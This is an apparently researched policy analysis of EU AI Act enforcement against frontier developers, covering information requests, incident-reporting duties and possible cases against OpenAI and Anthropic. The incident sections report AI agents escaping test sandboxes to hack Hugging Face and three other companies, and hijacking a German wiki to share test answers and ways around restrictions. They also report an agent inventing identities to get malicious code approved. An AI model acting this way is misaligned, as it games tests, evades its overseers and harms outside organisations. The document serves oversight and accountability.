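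The systemic-risk threshold therefore matters a great deal for these companies. DeepSeek published enough about V3, its model of December 2024, for outsiders to estimate the training compute. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters active at each step by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

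6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

V3's training compute was about a third of the 10^25 threshold. V3 was a strong model for its time, but the heavier duties would have applied to it only if the Commission had designated it. A successor trained with a little over three times as much compute would cross the threshold.

The Commission may also struggle to collect fines from a company with few European assets, and it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Alibaba is more exposed to enforcement than the other two because it sells cloud services in Europe.

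DeepSeek's dealings with Italian authorities give some idea of how it might respond. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked how the company handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. A year later Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek had committed to warn users more clearly about false answers. The company thus changed its product, at least slightly, under regulatory pressure.

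The Commission's statements don't show whether any of these five developers received a letter in August. Borak's report shows that some recipients were in Asia, but they could be Japanese or Korean companies. The statements also don't show which of the five have appointed an EU representative or published an adequate summary.

The summary is the easiest for an outsider to check, because the Act requires developers to publish it. It should be on the developer's website for each model released since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for most older models. It is harder to verify that a developer has appointed a representative, who must show the mandate to the AI Office on request but doesn't have to publish it. A representative with reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. A non-signatory that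 appoints a representative therefore gives the AI Office a possible source of warnings as well as a point of contact.

### Why a change by a non-signatory is stronger evidence

When a developer that signed the Code does what it said it would do, the Act may have made little difference, for the reasons Downs and colleagues gave about treaties. A developer that refused to sign, or ignored informal questions for a year, has shown that it would rather not do these things. If it does them after a formal request, enforcement is a more likely explanation.

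Suppose two developers publish training-data summaries by the end of 2027. One is a signatory that had always planned to publish, and the other had published nothing for a year. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the last column is for a reader who started at 50%.

| Developer that publishes | Probability if the rules bind | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
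|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 53% |
| Developer that had held out | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |

On the same figures, a signatory's failure to publish, if it had no consequences, would lower the estimate to 33%. That is a larger change than the increase from a signatory publishing as promised.

The copyright questions also come close to a natural experiment. In August 2026 the duty to publish a summary stayed the same, but companies could now be penalised for breaching it. The Commission then wrote to companies it had chosen partly because they hadn't complied. If many of them publish within a few months, after a year of not doing so, the change in enforcement is the obvious explanation. The security questions don't allow this test because nobody outside the companies knows what their security was like before.

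Companies may have reasons other than EU law to publish summaries of their training data. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data since January 2026, and a company that had already written one could adapt it for Europe with little effort. A summary that only repeats the Californian text would therefore be weak evidence that EU rules bind the company. A summary that fills in the Commission's template with details the company had not released elsewhere would be much stronger evidence, especially since disclosing sources may help copyright holders who want to sue.

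Even strong evidence of this kind would show only that the copyright and transparency duties bind. A company might agree to produce a document that takes its lawyers a few weeks and still refuse to let outsiders test its next model. Better evidence on the duties that matter most to frontier safety would be Meta giving independent evaluators access it had previously refused, or a Chinese developer notifying the Commission that a model had crossed the compute threshold. A developer signing the rest of the Code late would be weaker evidence, since it may only be committing to what it already does.

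### First step or paperwork

Some evidence suggests that the August letters were the first step of real enforcement. AFP described them as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Virkkunen had announced them in advance, saying that information requests "will become mandatory" once the powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The letters also went out quickly, in August, when much of Brussels is on holiday. Some went to companies that had not cooperated, which suggests that the AI Office was following up on particular failures.

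The Commission is also preparing the procedure for fines. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules that would normally give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The draft is only weak evidence that the Commission expects to fine anyone, because the Act requires it to adopt procedural rules in any case.

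However, sending a letter to 30 companies takes little effort. The Commission said it would not name the recipients because these were only simple requests, according to the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Companies that receive a questionnaire in private can hand it to their lawyers and change nothing else. In November, three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made a related complaint in an open letter. As Uuk summarises it, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and the EU needs the means to verify those claims. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow the requests with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The Commission had already faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of its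 enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

The letters do little to settle which reading is right, because the Commission would have sent them whether it meant to go further or only wanted to look active. The choice of recipients slightly favours the enforcement reading. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, Christoph argued earlier in 2026 that the order of the AI Office's early steps and its treatment of signatories would shape how seriously developers take the regime. If so, the Commission's response to bad answers matters more than the questions it asked.

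### Follow-ups to watch for by the end of 2027

A second round of requests would be ambiguous, because even an office that only collects paperwork sends reminders and annual questionnaires. Pointed questions to a few companies that had answered poorly would suggest escalation, especially if the Commission compelled them to reply by formal decision.

A fine for a poor answer would be the clearest sign that the Commission means to enforce Article 91. Even a small fine would show every other developer that the Commission checks the answers it receives. In May 2017, the Commission fined Meta (then called Facebook) €110 million for a misleading answer it gave in 2014, during the review of its purchase of WhatsApp. The company had said that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services. The fine came almost three years after the answer, partly because the Commission learned the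 truth only in 2016. With a similar delay, the first fine for an answer given in autumn 2026 would come in 2029.

Published findings are more likely than a fine by the end of 2027. The Commission could announce a preliminary finding against one company, or publish an anonymous summary of all the recipients' answers. A finding against a named company would be much stronger evidence of enforcement, but a summary would still show, for example, how many developers let outsiders test their models before release. The Commission could measure any change with a later round of requests.

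The next table puts rough numbers on these outcomes, sorted by the furthest step the Commission publicly takes against any recipient because of the August requests. It again starts from 50%. The probabilities are guesses meant to show the relative strength of each sign.

| Furthest public step by the end of 2027 | If the requests began real enforcement | If they were paperwork | New estimate for real enforcement |
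|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for a poor answer | 15% | 1% | 94% |
| Published findings, no fine | 25% | 4% | 86% |
| Second round only | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| Nothing | 25% | 60% | 29% |

The estimate stays fairly high even if the Commission is silent, because enforcement is slow and much of it is confidential. The draft rules on time limits would also let the Commission return to the same answers years later. The table covers only the Commission's actions. If the Commission takes no further public step but most of the companies that had published no summary produce detailed ones during 2027, the letters will have worked without a fine. If those companies still publish nothing and the Commission stays silent, developers will have learned that they can leave a public and easily checked duty unmet for more than two years, and will have little reason to expect stricter treatment on duties that outsiders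 cannot check.

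## Which AI agent incidents were reported to the AI Office

Most duties on systemic-risk models are hard to check from outside, but the duty to report serious incidents is a partial exception. A developer either files a report by a certain date or doesn't, and the Commission has sometimes been willing to say which. This became a practical question in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems or took over a website. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, often with internet access.)

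### What a developer must report, and when

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also send some reports to national authorities. The article, which the law firm act legal quotes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, does not set a deadline in days.

The Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49), quoted by DLA Piper (2025). It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

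- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The list also doesn't mention cyberattacks. If an agent breaks into a company's servers and does little damage, the developer could argue that none of the four harms occurred. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the Commission's non-binding guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

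The Code of Practice is more specific. It explicitly covers cyberattacks and gives signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, a deadline for reporting each type of harm. The deadlines below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's text.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
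| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The reporting period starts on the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be months after the event. The developer needs only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm, rather than proof. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response, and notes anything the developer doesn't yet know. A root cause analysis can come later.

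A developer that learns on 1 March that its agent has seriously breached a company's systems must report the breach by 6 March. If the incident is unresolved, the developer must send an update by 3 April and then at least every four weeks. It must file a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. But neither the Code nor the Act explains how bad a cybersecurity breach must be to count as "serious", and the law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. Under the Code, a report on a serious incident should include data on "near misses",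 defined as events in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The Code's reporting deadlines do not apply to a near miss alone.

### Hugging Face and the Anthropic tests

In July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and went to the police. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

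The day OpenAI made the connection is unclear. If it did so only after Hugging Face's announcement, the Code's five-day deadline fell on 21 July or later. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters describes a talk in which two OpenAI employees said that test agents had earlier coordinated with one another for about two months before anyone noticed. OpenAI stopped this, but a still-running model resumed the behaviour within two days, and the intrusion into Hugging Face followed. The earlier coordination was at most a near miss, so it probably did not start the five-day period.

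OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside companies earlier in the year, after a contractor mistakenly gave the models internet access. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company*, neither Anthropic nor the three companies had known about the break-ins before that week. Anthropic told the companies on Monday 27 July and the public on Thursday 30 July.

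On 31 July a Commission official said that the two developers had told the Commission about the incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). But Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a company blog post, and he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

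The official's account is better evidence on this point than Benifei's because the official was describing what the Commission had received, although the Commission had an interest in appearing well informed. Benifei may also have been right about what he could see, because members of parliament would not normally see a confidential message to the AI Office. The official didn't say how long before publication the messages arrived. In OpenAI's case, "before they become public" can only mean before the company admitted its role, since Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier.

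A company can tell the Commission about an incident without filing a formal report. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office under the Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but the filing date is not public. The officials said only that Anthropic had briefed them and would provide more information, so it is unclear whether Anthropic filed a formal report.

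Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required a report but might not require one for future incidents. Fischer and Presta consider this unsettled, because the intrusion arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. Küsters thinks OpenAI probably did not have to report it, because the Act exempts testing before release. However, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe.

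### The German website

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. Over two months they left about 18,000 messages there for one another, exchanging answers to test questions and ways around their restrictions. Researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day.

The following Monday, Commission spokesman Regnier told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*. He added that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and have to be precise about the measures a company plans to take. He declined to say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

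The filing date matters because OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks before the company acknowledged it, according to Reuters reporting that The Next Web cites. If OpenAI filed on 5 September, it met a 15-day deadline only if it learned of its agents' involvement on or after 21 August, or a five-day deadline only if it learned on or after 31 August. An August filing could have been on time even if OpenAI had known for weeks.

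There may also have been no deadline. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable damage, and The Next Web concluded that this kind of misbehaviour has no obvious reporting deadline. OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026).

Euractiv's article of 18 September contradicts the Commission, stating in passing that OpenAI had not reported the German website. Regnier's confirmation is stronger evidence because he spoke on the record for the body that receives the reports, and two news agencies carried his statement. Euractiv may have been distinguishing a formal serious-incident report from some other document, but its article doesn't explain the discrepancy.

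If Regnier was right, OpenAI reported an event that caused little visible harm and that the Act may not have required it to report. This would be better evidence than the Hugging Face report that the rules bind, provided OpenAI filed before it knew the researchers were about to publish. If it filed on the weekend of 5 September, it was more likely responding to the publicity.

### RubyGems

On 11 September, independent security researchers published an account saying that in May, OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaw.

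A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to report under EU rules, but the article notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

If OpenAI's description is right, it had nothing to report. Even if the agents attempted a cyberattack, as the researchers allege, the Code's five-day deadline covers a "serious cybersecurity breach", and a failed attempt looks more like a near miss. OpenAI could reasonably argue that no report was due, unless the agents got further than the researchers allege.

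It is not known when OpenAI learned of the episode, but the researchers' account was public by 11 September. Under the Code, signatories must watch media reports and research papers for signs of serious incidents, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. If the published account gave OpenAI reason to suspect a serious breach, the five days for reporting it ended on 16 September. That day, OpenAI published a new internal framework for disclosing its models' unexpected behaviour more quickly, and further examples of such behaviour. Two days later, Euractiv reported that the AI Office still had no formal report on RubyGems.

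Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly, because the company seemed to have reported only its worst case. That inference is weaker if OpenAI also reported the incident at the German website. OpenAI may then be using another test, such as whether its agents demonstrably changed someone else's system. The agents did this at DSEwiki, but OpenAI says it cannot confirm that they did it at RubyGems.

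The table compares the four incidents.

| Incident | When the developer knew | When the Commission knew | Formal report | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | By 21 July | Before OpenAI's announcement, according to the Commission | Yes, date unpublished | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Three companies hacked by Anthropic's models | By 27 July | Before 30 July, according to the Commission | Unconfirmed | 30 July |
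| German website | Weeks before 5 September | By 7 September | Yes, according to the Commission; Euractiv disagrees | 4 September |
| RubyGems | By 11 September at the latest, when researchers published | By 18 September | No | 11 September |

### Why reporting is a good test of the rules

Many safety measures satisfy both American and European law, but only EU law requires reports to the AI Office. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 has since required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of such an incident is narrow, and Fischer and Presta found that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met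 it.

Developers also had little established practice of reporting incidents to governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had agreed to share information about threats with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but it was unclear how they used the agreement.

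An Australian case suggests what a developer might do when no such rule applies. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised. OpenAI told the Commission about Hugging Face sooner, at most a few weeks after the intrusion. The EU duty may explain the difference, but Hugging Face had already alerted the police and the public, so OpenAI had to act quickly whatever the law required.

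### Where the test is weak

Because the reporting threshold is unclear, a missing report is much weaker evidence about whether the rules bind. As an invented example, suppose a developer in OpenAI's position would fail to report a reportable incident with probability 0.2 if the rules bind and 0.7 if they do not. If RubyGems was certainly reportable, the missing report would lower a reader's estimate that the rules bind from 50% to 22%. If there is only a 40% chance that it was reportable, and the developer never reports an incident that isn't, the probability of seeing no report becomes 0.68 if the rules bind and 0.88 if they do not, so the estimate falls only to 44%. Doubt about the law would also weaken the evidence with other, similar figures.

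Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, produced more borderline cases. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's agent. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* reports that in the worst case, the agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a person to approve it. The institute found no real-world harm. A developer could treat the episode as a near miss, though a cautious one might report it.

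Confidentiality is the other main weakness. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. That delay is consistent with Google having told the AI Office within five days or not at all. Likewise, the lack of a confirmed report on Anthropic's July incidents is not evidence that Anthropic filed none.

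Outsiders can also count only the incidents they hear about, so a developer that reports every minor breach in confidence can look the same to them as one that successfully hides its incidents. A developer may even fail to notice an incident. Outside researchers exposed the German episode, and the three companies that Anthropic's models hacked had not noticed the intrusions.

The dates are weak evidence that the Commission's new powers made developers report more. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face incident in July, before the Commission could issue fines, but filed no report on RubyGems in September, after it gained that power. The severity and publicity of the Hugging Face case probably explain more of this difference than the powers do. Reporting can also lead to more scrutiny. The AI Office later judged OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure insufficient and asked the company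 further questions (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*; Fischer and Presta). A developer that expects such questions has a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

### What 2027 could add

The best new evidence would be a run of incidents for which the Commission confirms whether the developer reported before outsiders exposed the problem. Suppose five clearly reportable incidents become public by the end of 2027, and that a developer reports each one in time with probability 0.8 if the rules bind and 0.4 if they do not. A reader who starts at 50% would then arrive at these estimates:

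| Reported in time | New estimate that the rules bind |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 84% |
| 3 of 5 | 47% |
| 2 of 5 | 13% |

The estimate should change much less if all five incidents came from one company, because the reports would all result from the same reporting policy. Reports from several developers would be more informative, particularly if some had not signed the Code. A prompt report of an embarrassing incident that nobody else had noticed would be stronger evidence than a report of one already in the newspapers.

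The Commission could make it much easier to test whether the rules bind developers by publishing the date of each report, or even just yearly totals and the typical delay. It could also explain whether developers must report failed attacks and misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm. If it decided that the RubyGems incident was not reportable, the lack of a report would no longer be evidence that the rules don't bind. If it decided that the incident was reportable and OpenAI then filed late, that would show that the Commission can enforce the duty, but not that developers follow it unprompted.

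Confidence that EU rules bind frontier developers should fall if researchers expose another clearly serious incident that a developer had known about for months, the Commission confirms that it received no report, and nothing happens to the developer. A fine for late reporting would raise confidence, especially if developers then began to report faster. From January 2027, faster reporting will be harder to attribute to EU rules, because 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois will give developers a separate reason to investigate incidents quickly. But both states use essentially California's narrow definition of a reportable incident, so American law would still be hard to credit for a prompt report to the AI Office about an intrusion that injured nobody.

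## The possible formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The incidents of 2026 could lead to the first formal proceedings under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. By 6 December the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic at least twice and was studying their answers, but it had not announced a case against either company.

### From the September warning to the December report

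On 11 September, the day researchers accused OpenAI's agents of attacking RubyGems, a journalist asked the Commission about the company's series of incidents. Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier added that the Commission was in close contact with both companies and could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". According to Cornelißen, the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over particular incidents.

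The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the experts warned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices. They also feared that many incidents went unreported.

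The Commission's account of the October meeting mentions only a discussion. A formal alert about a model would go further and would require a simple majority of the panel's members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can act without an alert, but one from independent experts would help it answer a complaint that a case was political.

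OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal information requests, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report. The requests had probably gone out by 9 October, when Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Brussels was demanding information from both. That day Virkkunen also gave the Scientific Panel more detail about the Commission's first requests to developers of the most advanced models. One question was whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of, which is close to what went wrong in both cases.

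The Commission asked more questions in November. Uuk summarises a report by Maximilian Henning of the news outlet Rapporteur, in which a Commission spokesperson described them. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

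The question about changed practices helps show whether the rules bind, but a truthful answer would not settle it. Both companies had strong reasons to tighten their testing after hacking other organisations, whatever EU law required. A dated list of changes would still help, because a safeguard adopted in July, before the Commission could fine anyone, is weaker evidence of the AI Act's influence than one adopted a week after a formal request.

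On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission could open them that month, or the decision could slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". Both accounts can be true, since officials can prepare a case while they read the replies. But Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the plan could change.

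Press reports use the word "investigation" loosely. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies, but the Commission had only sent them questions. Formal proceedings begin with a separate decision, which the Commission takes when it is considering a fine.

The autumn questions are better evidence of enforcement than the August letters to more than 30 companies, because the AI Office asked about particular events, rejected the companies' first responses, used a formal power and then asked again. An office that only wanted to look active could have stopped after the first exchange. None of this shows that the questions changed what either company did.

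### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Both companies' best defence is that they were testing models when the break-ins happened. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the developer places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On a plain reading, an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so the duties in Article 55 can't apply to it.

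According to Bot Mutiny, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. Küsters relied on the same exemption to conclude that OpenAI probably didn't have to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), he describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. Such a law fits badly with an unreleased model that has already interacted with real systems.

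The Commission relies on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and the Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model". The notification rules support this reading, because a developer may have to notify the Commission of a model months before releasing it, so at least one duty in the Act seems to apply during development.

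Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs. He told Soares that it can obtain access to models, require mitigation and ultimately recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". That phrase leaves open what the Office can do about a model that has never been on the market.

The two articles can be reconciled by reading Article 55 to impose no duties before a model's release, but to require the developer from then on to deal with every risk from the model, including risks that arose during development. However, a model can escape or be stolen before release, and under this reading the developer's duty to prevent that would begin too late.

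An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower version of the Commission's position, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Scannell responds that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it got out of a test.

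The official's version is hard to reconcile with the lifecycle argument, except as a decision about priorities. If the duties apply from pre-training onwards, a careless risk assessment breaches the Act even if the model never escapes. To argue that the duties begin with an escape, the Commission has to identify where the Act provides for that, and Article 55 doesn't mention escapes. The text therefore supports the lifecycle argument better. The reported cases also rely on that argument, since Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The escape argument is easier to defend politically because it wouldn't apply the duties to ordinary research.

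Article 2 also makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which remains covered by the Act. This exception is of limited help to the Commission because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and neither company planned to test its models on other organisations' computers.

### How the arguments apply to each company

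The Commission's case against OpenAI looks stronger than its case against Anthropic. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance says that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, was already available in Europe. The exemption covers only testing before a model is on the market, so it shouldn't apply to further tests of a model OpenAI was already selling.

OpenAI could reply that the tested version differed from the product, for instance because it lacked some of the product's safeguards. That reply would fail under the Commission's guidelines if both versions came from the same large pre-training run, because the guidelines treat such versions as a single model. The same reasoning could extend the duties to an unreleased model that shared a pre-training run with a product. But this part of the guidelines is not binding, and no court has tested it. It could also help OpenAI, which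 would have until August 2027 to bring every model from that run into compliance if one of them had been on the market before August 2025.

The intrusion must also have a connection to the EU. Hugging Face is an American company, but it operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU, according to the Euronews report. The connection is less clear for Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that the Commission was still asking whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU. If all three of Anthropic's victims were outside the EU and the models involved were unreleased, the escape argument would fail, and the Commission would have to rely entirely on the lifecycle argument.

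Timing is another obstacle to fines. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes the Digital SME Alliance calling it "an uncomfortable coincidence" that the Hugging Face intrusion came just days before the Commission's powers began. The duties in Article 55 already applied in July, but the article on fines did not apply until 2 August. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of an offence, so a fine for the July intrusion alone would be open to challenge, as would a fine for Anthropic's break-ins earlier in the year.

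The Commission could answer that the breach continued. If OpenAI's assessment of the risk of escape was inadequate in July and remained so in September, the later period would fall under the fining rules. The Commission would then need evidence about the company's practices after 2 August, which may be one reason it asked in November what had changed. It faces no such obstacle if it only wants better safeguards, because an order to reduce a present risk doesn't punish past conduct.

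To impose a fine for a breach of the Act, the Commission must also show intention or negligence. Gori raised a similar question with Soares about EU product liability law, which allows manufacturers to plead that they lost control of a product unwillingly. Both companies can truthfully say they didn't want their models to hack anyone, but what they did to prevent it matters more. Anthropic's contractor gave the models internet access by mistake. At OpenAI, a model resumed misbehaving within two days of the company stopping it. OpenAI's case looks worse because the company had a warning.

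A misleading answer to one of the autumn requests would be the easiest breach to punish. The companies answered after the fining powers began, and the Commission would be fining them for the answer rather than for their testing, so it could avoid much of the argument about scope and timing. It would still have to prove that the answer was misleading.

### How formal proceedings would work

The European Commission's final procedural rules for fines, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), date from 20 July 2026 and took effect on 10 August. Article 5 allows the Commission to open proceedings against a developer that could lead to a fine. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model or require changes without first opening proceedings, so opening a case would add the prospect of a fine to powers it already has.

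The regulation's rules on proceedings do not require the Commission to announce that it has opened a case. When the Commission opened its main cases under the Digital Services Act, it announced them in press releases, and it would probably do the same here.

**Interim measures.** Before opening a case, the Commission can order urgent measures if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, one that looks justified at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, which the Commission can otherwise request under Article 93.

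A developer would have good grounds to challenge an order imposing interim measures under the AI Act. The Act's provisions on fines do not mention such measures, whereas the Digital Services Act itself gives the Commission the power to impose them. For the AI Act, the power appears only in a regulation that the Commission wrote to fill in procedural details, and EU law doesn't let the Commission add essential elements to a law that way. The Commission may therefore save this power for an emergency, or use it mainly as a threat.

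**Preliminary findings and the reply.** After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for longer. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

**Access to the file.** The developer can see the Commission's evidence only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but may not show it to the developer. The Commission's internal documents are not disclosed to anyone.

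The developer may use what it learns from the Commission's file only in that case or in related AI Act proceedings. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also faces a lawsuit in San Francisco, in which a legal non-profit alleges that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. If Hugging Face gave evidence to the Commission, OpenAI could not use documents from the file in its defence in California.

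If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision. If a complaint from a company that builds products on the model started the case, that company can comment before the decision. Being hacked by an agent does not give a victim such as Hugging Face this right. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer supplied misleading information, if its measures prove ineffective, or if the risks from the model change significantly.

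The Commission can make a developer's commitments binding under Article 93 of the AI Act and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks those commitments.

The final regulation keeps the draft's five-year limit on fines and its ten-year maximum. The period runs from the conduct, or from its end if it continues, and excludes time spent in the EU's courts. Investigative action, such as an information request or the opening of proceedings, can restart the five years. For an intrusion in July 2026, the first deadline would be July 2031, and the October request moved it to October 2031. Further restarts could extend it as far as July 2036. The Commission can therefore let all of 2027 pass without losing its chance to fine either company.

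### How long a case could take

The Digital Services Act is the best guide to timing because the Commission enforces it through similar steps, often against large American companies. The Commission's case against the social network X began much as the AI cases have. It sent X a formal information request on 12 October 2023 and opened proceedings on 18 December. It issued preliminary findings on 12 July 2024 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after it opened proceedings.

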